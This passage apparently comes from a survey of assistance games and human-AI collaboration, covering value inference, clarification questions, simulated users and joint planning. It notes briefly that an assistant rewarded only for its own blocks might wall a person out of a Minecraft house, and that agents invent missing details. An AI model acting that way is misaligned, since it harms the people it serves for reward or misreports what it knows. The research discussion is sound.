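In the examples so far, the person acts to get a result and isn't trying to teach. The exception is the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, but the solution there required the person to be perfectly rational and to have agreed with the robot beforehand on what her actions would signal.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, dropped both requirements. They kept the noisily rational rule but changed what it measures:

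$$P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp(\beta\,Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta))$$

Here $Q$ is the best result the team can expect if she takes action $a^H$, given the state of the world $s$, the robot's action $a^R$ and the robot's current belief $b$. An action that corrects a mistaken belief now has a higher value, so she is more likely to take it. The robot uses the same formula to interpret what she does, which creates the same circularity as in the original assistance game. Fisac and colleagues solve it by working backwards from the end of the task and finding, at each step, values and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

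In one example, a woman wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, and only the salad needs spinach. At her second turn she waits, and the outcome depends on how the robot interprets this. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe doesn't correct its belief, and the meal fails. A robot that expects her actions to teach it what she wants infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and it switches to soup.

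In simulations with four possible recipes and a fairly reliable person ($\beta$ = 5), pairs that taught and interpreted in this way cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs using ordinary inference. The advantage shrank when the person was less reliable ($\beta$ = 1), with success rates of 29% and 24%.

The equations can also have more than one solution. If a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, the natural code is for each button to mean the object of the same color. The reverse code is also a solution, and it works equally well as long as the person and the robot both use it. People usually settle on the obvious code without discussion, and Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need some account of how people do this.

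### A test with people

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used real people as the teachers. Each participant commanded three robot scouts that had to cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. The scouts had to balance four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The researchers gave each participant a set of weights for these goals, adding up to 100%, and the scouts had to infer the weights.

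In each round, every scout proposed a route and the participant accepted or rejected it. The scouts began with equal weights for all four goals, then shifted the weights towards values that made the participant's answers likely. They also assumed that she chose her answers to teach them, so they compared her combination of three yes-or-no answers with what the other seven possible combinations would have taught them.

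The 135 participants, all students, formed three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a short reason for each, for example that the route was among the top 1% for saving time. The third saw these reasons, how much each route would set back the other goals, and how the scouts' weights were changing. The scouts learned by the same method in all three groups.

Yuan and colleagues compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation reached about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. If there are no ties, 0.5 means the scouts ordered about three-quarters of the six pairs of goals correctly. Most of this learning happened in the first quarter of the game. Since only the explanations differed between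 groups, participants who knew the reasons for a proposal must have given more informative answers.

The researchers also asked participants to estimate the weights the scouts were using. Those who saw no explanations didn't get better at this, even after watching what the scouts proposed for about 15 rounds. People's estimates settled halfway through the game with full explanations, and three-quarters of the way through with short ones. The full explanations made people better judges of the scouts, but the scouts learned about as much from people who saw the short ones. The average game lasted 32 minutes with full explanations and 22 with short ones.

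The alignment was "bidirectional" in the sense that the scouts estimated the participant's values and she formed a picture of what they had inferred, which could help her notice when their estimate was wrong. Her own values stayed the same throughout.

The scouts had an easier task in the experiment than they would in ordinary life. Participants worked from weights on the screen, so they never had to discover what they wanted, and the scouts already had a list of the four goals that could matter. No group played with scouts that lacked the assumption about teaching, so the results can't show whether it helped. Yuan and colleagues also left for later work the question of whether better alignment improved the team's performance. Explanations made no significant difference to how much people trusted the scouts, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

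### Values and mistakes look alike

All of these methods assume some known relation between what people value and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The system observes only the behaviour. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the system knows what the person would do in every situation.

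The walk home shows how this can happen. One man values the long route at 2 and the short one at 1, and chooses with a $\beta$ of 1. Another values them at −2 and −1, so he would be better off on the short route, but he tends to choose what is worse for him, with a $\beta$ of −1. Multiplying each value by $\beta$ gives 2 for the long route and 1 for the short one in both cases, so both men take the long route with probability 0.73. Their probabilities would also match in any other choice they might face. A system that sends both men down the long route helps the first and harms the second, and it can't tell from their behavior which man is which.

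The second man sounds absurd, but telling the system to prefer the simpler explanation would not rule him out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure the two men are about equally simple, since reversing a pair of signs takes very little code. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, they want precisely whatever they do, so they never make a mistake.

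An explanation of someone's behavior that most people would accept has to include human biases in detail, which makes it longer than one that leaves them out. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to reproduce that difference.

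People nonetheless routinely distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make, and often agree in these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a system needs some of them built in. Noisy rationality includes the normative assumption that $\beta$ is positive.

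Asking the person doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour, and the system has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. It would likewise need some information about how nervous people edit to tell whether the edits to the birthday speech came from taste or nerves.

The theorem concerns what a system can learn with no assumptions, so it doesn't show that sensible assumptions often fail. When they do fail, it is usually for a more ordinary reason than a negative $\beta$, such as a false belief. Suppose a man prizes speed but wrongly believes that the long route is quicker, so he takes it every night. Noisy rationality allows for random slips, but not for a mistake he repeats for the same reason each time. After five nights, a system that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 gives odds of more than 8,000 to one that he prizes safety.

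### Partners who expect copies of themselves

Wrong predictions about people cause problems even when everyone knows the goal. Overcooked is a video game in which players share a kitchen and cook to order. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version for one person and one AI agent in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. They share the goal of serving as many soups as possible, so the agent only has to work out what its partner will do next.

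Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by having them play with copies of themselves, a method that had produced champion-level programs for games such as Go. These agents came to expect a partner who played as they did. Being wrong about this is fairly safe in a competitive game. In one small example, an agent that expects 3 points against a perfect opponent gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8, but its partner doesn't do what it expected, and both get 1.

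Agents trained with copies of themselves failed in this way in the kitchens. In one with two pots, they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

For comparison, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a neural network to imitate the players. They then trained a new agent with that network as its partner. Sixty people recruited online each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The new agent scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

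This advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the imitation could not do. They also found that a small error in a human model can do more harm than its size suggests. An agent that planned around one imitation got stuck in loops when they paired it with a second imitation, trained on other recordings of people playing the same game.

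A varied set of training partners can still leave out preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where making onion soup is the most efficient way to score. An agent's training partners had therefore all learned to make it, in different ways, and none of them preferred anything else. When the agent worked with someone who disliked onions and gathered only tomatoes, it spoiled the tomato soup.

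Carroll and colleagues had also suggested that agents trained in many different kitchens might learn habits general enough to suit people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. They first trained a population of agents in randomly generated kitchens and kept copies from early, middle and late in training, so that the partners would differ in skill. They then trained a final agent with this population. This agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner.

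Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens that the new agent had never seen. They scored highest with the new agent and rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. This suggests that an agent can learn to work with people without recordings of them, as long as its training partners are varied enough. But everyone in these games was trying to serve soup, so the results concern how well an agent anticipates people and leave open whether it could discover what they value.

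### Which human model works best

In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, only the person sees the blueprint of the house, so the assistant has to infer what to build from what the person does. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of human behavior to train the assistant, so they recorded five people over 18 building sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. They compared eight models on two measures. Prediction error is low when a model assigns high probability to what people did. The other measure is how much of a house the model builds on its own in a given time, which should match the amount people build.

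| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with helper | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, trained on solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, trained on helped sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
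| Imitation, trained on both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| Imitation plus planning, helped sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| Imitation plus planning, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The two reward-seeking models learned to finish the house by trial and error, using different training algorithms. The PPO model approximates noisy rationality, the rule behind most of the theory, and it predicted people's actions worst of all the models. It also built more than twice as much as people did in the first five minutes. People probably have habits that don't affect the reward, such as the order in which they lay blocks, and a model based on reward alone can't predict those habits.

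The imitation models predicted single actions best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated over a session. The last type of model starts from an imitation model and plans ahead, choosing moves that are both human-like and useful. It was slightly worse at predicting the next action but much closer to people's pace. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained on imitation plus planning seemed to do best, and one of these, called AssistanceZero after its training algorithm, was used in the study with real players.

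Next-action accuracy was therefore not enough to identify the best model for training an assistant. But the recordings included only five people, so the ranking might change for players with other habits or skill levels.

### Simulated users and real ones

A human model for a conversational assistant has to produce sentences, so the obvious candidate is another language model. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting one to play the user if assistance games are used to train chat assistants, and Kim and colleagues trained their assistant this way. In 2026, researchers compared such simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a user asks an AI agent for help with something such as changing a flight or returning an order. The researchers in these studies gave people goals to act out, so the comparisons show how people pursue a goal in conversation,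 but not whether a simulator would have the same goals as a real customer.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, all dealing with the same agent. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its conversations, results and ratings matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

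Real customers were terse, with short messages making up 29% of theirs, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. People gave details gradually, while simulated users often provided a full name, email address and order number at once. When things went badly, people complained, while simulated users tended to politely try another approach. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

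These simulators give an assistant too little practice at learning values, because it has little to infer from a user who volunteers everything and gets few corrections from one who rarely objects. The benchmark's automatic scoring was also a poor guide to what people thought. Human users judged that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded.

Stronger models have since appeared, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably imitate users more realistically. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or behave like people all scored below the best general-purpose models. In a small trial, instructions based on how the real participants had behaved made one simulator more lifelike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

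The mismatch also varies between groups of people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran 18 of the shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. Simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks. The agent had never completed these with a simulated user, but it completed 31% of them with Americans. On tasks of medium difficulty, simulation overestimated the agent's success, with a rate of 60% compared with 39% for Americans. Switching from one simulator to another also raised the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67% to 76%.

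Among the Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the AAVE speakers. Among those aged 55 and over, the agent's success rates were 52.1% with white speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Seshadri and colleagues found no significant differences between the countries. Testing this agent only on simulated users would therefore have given a developer the least reliable results for the Americans it served worst.

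## Deciding when to ask and when to act

A man tells an AI assistant to book a table at Luigi's for Friday. The restaurant has two branches, and the assistant estimates from his past bookings that there is a 70% chance he means the one near his office. It can book that branch, ask him which one he means, or book it and let him correct the mistake if he wanted the other.

Suppose the right table is worth 10 to him and the wrong one is worth nothing. Booking without asking is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If a question takes time and attention that he values at 1, and his answer settles the matter, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. But if he can switch the booking afterwards at a loss of 2, booking first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4. The assistant should then book first, because he has to switch only when the guess is wrong, while he would have to answer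 the question every time.

The figure of 9.4 is correct only if he catches every mistake in time. If he catches only half of them, because he doesn't always read the confirmation email, booking first is worth 8.2 and the assistant should ask after all. Booking first is better only if he catches more than five mistakes in six.

### What a question is worth

The value of information, which gave the robot its reason to defer in the off-switch game, also determines when a question is worth asking. In the restaurant example, his answer raises the expected result from 7 to 10, so the question is worth 3 before its cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same calculation to assistants built on language models. The value of acting now, on the current belief $b$, is

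$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

where $U(\theta, a)$ is how much action $a$ is worth to someone with goal $\theta$. The value of a question $q$ is then

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers and $b_y$ is the belief after hearing answer $y$. The assistant subtracts the cost of each question from its value and asks the best one. When no question is worth its cost, it acts.

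A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action. Asking whether the dinner is for a birthday might tell the assistant a lot about the evening, but wouldn't help it choose a branch. A question is also worthless if the person can't answer it. The assistant would learn more by showing a draft to the woman who hadn't decided whether to tease her father than by asking her.

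A common alternative, asking until the assistant is, say, 80% sure of its best guess, ignores what is at stake. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure which of two playlists the man wants, the right one is worth 1, and asking carries a penalty of 0.5. Asking would gain 0.3 on average, less than the penalty, so the assistant should just play something. With the same confidence and the same penalty, it should ask about the restaurant. An 80% threshold would make it ask in both cases.

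Dong and colleagues compared the two rules on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In the games, the assistant had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. The researchers tuned the confidence threshold by hand for each task and each penalty for asking. They did not tune the value-of-information rule, but it still matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

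Both rules depend on the assistant's probabilities being about right. If it is 95% sure of the branch when it should be 70% sure, it will value the question at only 0.5, skip it, and get 7 on average instead of 9. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that language-model agents tend to be overconfident. He also points out that a single confidence figure doesn't separate two reasons an agent may be unsure: the task is hard, or the request is vague. Only a vague request calls for a question to the user.

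Matsnev therefore had models report their confidence in their next action separately from how incomplete the request was, and made them ask a question when the incompleteness rating passed a threshold. Half of the test tasks lacked an important detail. Each model's score combined how many of these tasks it asked about with how many of its questions were needed. On household tasks, scores averaged 73% higher than when the models reported a single confidence rating.

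### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

REVOIR is a method for making this decision in ordinary language, where nobody can list every possible goal. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. It treats the conversation as an assistance game and needs no extra training. One of their test questions was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. REVOIR deals with such a question in four steps:

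1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the scores become weights that add up to 1.
2. To value acting, the model drafts an answer and scores it against each possible meaning. The weighted average is the value of giving that answer now. If the user can reply, REVOIR also simulates a correction for each meaning and adds the expected value of a second attempt.
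3. To value asking, the model proposes five questions and simulates the user's answer to each one under each meaning. It then updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it.
4. REVOIR subtracts the cost of the words the user would have to read and write. It asks the best question if that has a higher value than acting, and otherwise gives its answer.

Many earlier methods assume that the conversation ends once the assistant answers, so they leave out the value of being corrected. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with and without corrections on ambiguous factual questions. Correctness runs from 0 to 1, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.495 when it answered at once and only 0.619 when it had already seen the right answer.

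| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Correctness | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 4.4 | 0.551 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.567 |
| Ask whatever reduces uncertainty most | 6.9 | 0.523 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Let the model reason and decide | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |

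When users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked half as many questions, while the method that asked until uncertainty was low asked more than twice as many. Three of the four methods then gave equally good answers, so REVOIR's advantage was that it asked less of the user.

An assistant can answer some ambiguous requests without asking or guessing, by covering several possible meanings. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered the Santa question by listing the actors from several versions. When it was allowed to reason first, its direct answers scored higher than those of every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalize length. But an assistant can't cover every possibility when it has to cook one omelette.

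In the second test, the assistant prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users whose profiles it had been given as examples and 56.0% for new users. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without any example profiles, REVOIR satisfied about 50%.

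REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Some of that gain must come from how REVOIR inferred preferences from the answers, not only from when it asked, since the other assistant had more answers to work with. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that tracking each preference separately helped a lot.

They also tested whether models would ask more sensibly with more reasoning. On the factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers did not consistently improve. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The models seemed to use the extra effort to improve their answers to the question as they had understood it, rather than to check whether they had understood it.

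All the users in these experiments were simulated. Nine people read some of the factual conversations and agreed with the simulated user's verdict on the final answer in 72 of 89 cases. They were more lenient than the simulated user, agreeing with only 8 of its 18 rejections. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user declined to answer a fifth of its requests for clarification, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." But it plans only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it leads to a better one.

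### When an answer comes too late

An agent that works for an hour can ask at any point, and the value of an answer changes as the work proceeds. In an example from Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, an agent spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They express the effect as an upper limit:

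$$\mathrm{VoI}(t) \le \mathrm{VoI}(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

Here $C(t)$ is the share of the work done by time $t$ that depended on the missing detail. To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues removed one detail from each task's instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks involving software tools. "Goal" means the agent did not know what to produce, and "input" means it did not know which data to use.

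| When the agent got the missing detail | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Giving the agent information about the input late was worse than never giving it, perhaps because the agent had already built its work around another source. Some figures come from only a handful of tasks. Other details stay useful for longer. In code repair, learning a missing rule when 90% of the work was done still raised success from 56% to 68%.

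When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide for themselves whether and when to ask questions, none asked early enough about goals. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, but other tests point to the same weakness. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes several, including one in which ten models asked too little, a problem that worsened as conversations grew longer, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

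Agents could avoid late questions by asking everything before they start. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this in *SWE-Clar*, using 100 software projects based on real jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance site Upwork. The agent first questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements. It then builds the software with no further help, while a separate copy of the agent answers questions about what the client wanted.

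GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on the questions about requirements and delivering working software for 67 of the 100 projects. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and delivered 63. The agents had instructions to ask about critical details, so the test measures how well they ask, but not whether they would have asked unprompted. Across nine models, those that understood the requirements better also delivered more working software, but that may be because stronger models are better at both.

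The real conversations behind these projects suggest a limit to asking everything first. When clients revealed requirements after their initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so an agent that can ask questions only at the start would have to anticipate them.

### Training an assistant to ask

As Laidlaw and colleagues objected, training that scores each reply by itself discourages questions, because the benefit of a question appears only in later replies. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other asks how the function should work. A judge that scored only helpfulness preferred the code, although it was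 wrong.

CollabLLM instead scores a reply by where the conversation goes next. For each candidate reply $m$, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The score is the average result over these simulated continuations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal, which the assistant can't see. The reward $R^*$ adds a score for completing the task to a judge's score for how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. With this method, the question about the function scored much higher than the code. Looking ahead two turns gave a good balance between accuracy and the amount of computation.

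Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the share of correct solutions rose from 12.5% to 16.5% in mathematics and from 11% to 13% in programming. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked more often when it didn't need to, answering only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

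In the CollabLLM study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. People took longest with the prompted model because it kept asking unnecessary questions. One participant said CollabLLM made you think "of things you never thought of", while another complained about having to repeat information. Participants rated their own documents, so the study shows they liked the results, but not whether the documents matched what they had wanted at the start.

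It is also hard to tell which replies in a long conversation contributed to its result. If an assistant asks six questions and then writes a program that works, only two of the questions may have mattered. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a critic, a second model that scores each turn. During training, the critic has access to the finished program the user has in mind, which the assistant does not, so it can judge whether a question is about something that matters.

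The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one of which ended better than the other. Its training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t A(o^+_t, a^+_t, c) - \beta \sum_t A(o^-_t, a^-_t, c)\right)$$

where $A$ is the score for a reply $a_t$ after conversation $o_t$, and $c$ is the hidden program. The plus signs mark the better conversation, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The critic therefore learns to give the better conversation a higher total, and in doing so to spread that total over its turns. For each turn, the assistant then produces 16 possible replies, the critic ranks them, and training makes replies from the top half more likely than those from the bottom half.

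On programming tasks, Llama-3.1-8B without further training succeeded 6.9% of the time when it had to answer at once and 22.4% when it could talk to a simulated colleague first. Training on whole conversations without a critic raised this to 34.4%, and SWEET-RL raised it to 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o, a much larger model. When the critic had no access to the hidden program, success fell to 31.2%. In web design, the SWEET-RL model's pages came closer to the target than GPT-4o's in 48.2% of cases, compared with 42.8% for the model trained without a critic.

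This method suits tasks in which the user already knows what result they want. The simulated colleague could consult the finished program or web page, and the critic could use it to grade questions. No such reference exists when a user is still deciding what to ask for.

Neither method trained its assistant with real users, and the choice of simulated user affects how well training works. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. When the simulator was a language model told to play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, which was not a detectable difference. That rose to 58% when the simulator had learned from messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

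Using a larger model to play the user didn't help on a benchmark of real requests, but using a larger version of the simulator trained on real messages did. CollabLLM also used a language model to play the user, and people still preferred the resulting assistant, so training with a role-playing model can work. The two studies used different models, tasks and rewards, and neither explains why their results differed.

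### What questions do to the people who answer them

In the restaurant calculation, the only drawback of asking a question is the time it takes to answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found another drawback in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements on the screen. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before giving its recommendation. Two of the three recommendations broke one of the listed requirements.

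In the lock example, the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. A flawed recommendation matched the participant's answer but was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when one of the listed requirements was installation within a week.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
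| Satisfied with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was a benefit. People who had answered questions asked for fewer changes to suit their tastes, because the recommendations already suited them. But they also accepted more mistakes, mainly in the parts the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere.

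Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so they hadn't simply come to think better of it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or that a recommendation looks right because it reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Participants also didn't have to live with their decisions, and they might have checked more carefully if they had.

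The original calculation can include this loss. Suppose one recommendation in five breaks a requirement, and a flawed one is worth nothing. If questions make people accept 13 percentage points more of the flawed ones, they lower the expected value of asking by 0.2 × 0.13 × 10 = 0.26. Asking about the restaurant is still better when the booking can't be changed, because it beats acting by 2, but a question with an advantage below 0.26 would no longer be worth asking. To reduce this loss, Zheng and colleagues propose that the assistant run extra checks on the parts of its answer that it has asked about, since its user is least likely to catch mistakes there.

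## Planning a task together

A well-chosen question settles one detail, but a task with many steps also needs *joint planning*, in which a person and an AI system decide who will do what and revise the plan as they go. Two cooks making the same dinner can each have a sensible plan and still spoil the meal because both need the oven at seven.

### What a joint plan adds

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, set out what people or machines need in order to plan together. Their theory is called SharedPlans. In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. They have a collaborative plan if:

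- they agree on a recipe for the dinner as a whole, at least in outline, and each knows that the other agrees;
- each intends that the dinner gets made;
- each intends that the other succeeds;
- every part has its own plan, which belongs to Kate, to Dan or to both.

With two separate plans, Kate and Dan would not be committed to each other's success. Kate doesn't intend to make the lasagna, but she intends that Dan succeed in making it. She therefore has to consider whether he needs the pan she was going to use, and tell him if she sees a conflict. She doesn't have to know his recipe, but both of them must know how they will make the dessert. Grosz and Kraus added the commitment to each other's success, which an earlier version of the theory left out.

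The plan can have gaps. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, and she and Dan can start cooking before they have worked everything out. As they go, they fill in the missing parts and change any steps that fail.

*On Acting Together* (1990) defines joint commitment in formal logic and argues that a team has to care about the state of the whole effort, which often requires communication. If Dan burns the lasagna and doesn't tell Kate, she will keep preparing a dinner that isn't going to happen.

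An agent committed to helping must still decide when help is worth giving. In *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning*, Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009) found that agents that used decision theory to make this choice did better than agents that followed fixed rules in every case they tested.

Grosz and Kraus argued that designers have to build collaboration into a system from the start because they can't patch it on later. An assistance game builds in the common goal, but the assistant still has to learn how to divide the work and when to help.

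### Building a house without the blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues designed a Minecraft game to test whether an assistant can learn to help build a house when only the player sees the blueprint. Both can move around a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, placing and breaking blocks. Each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. There are about $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals.

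Each turn's reward is the drop in the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to finish the house. A correct block therefore earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, whoever places it. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while decorating the finished house requires a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when good results follow them. The assistant learned to build little or nothing before it had learned to guess well. The shared reward is a noisy signal because it also rises and falls with what the person does, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that touching blocks loses points. An assistant that is right about one block in ten loses 0.8 points per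 block on average, while one that stands still loses nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which removes the noise from the person's actions. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting. It can't earn reward for a block she has already laid correctly, so it might earn more by walling her out of the house. A shared reward doesn't create this incentive, because her correct blocks count toward the assistant's reward too.

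### How AssistanceZero looks ahead

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by playing out possible continuations before each move. In chess, the rules determine what position follows a move and who has won. In the building game, what happens next depends on the person, and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore has to predict both. Its neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

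- a policy, which gives a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come;
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- a human action prediction, which gives the probability of each thing the person might do next.

The number of possible houses is huge, so the network predicts the goal by estimating the probability of each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations. This requires a manageable 11,000 probabilities instead of one for every possible house.

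To choose an action, AssistanceZero runs many short simulations, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search:

1. It picks an assistant action to try. It favours actions that the policy rates highly, that have worked well in earlier simulations or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the state that would result and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses.
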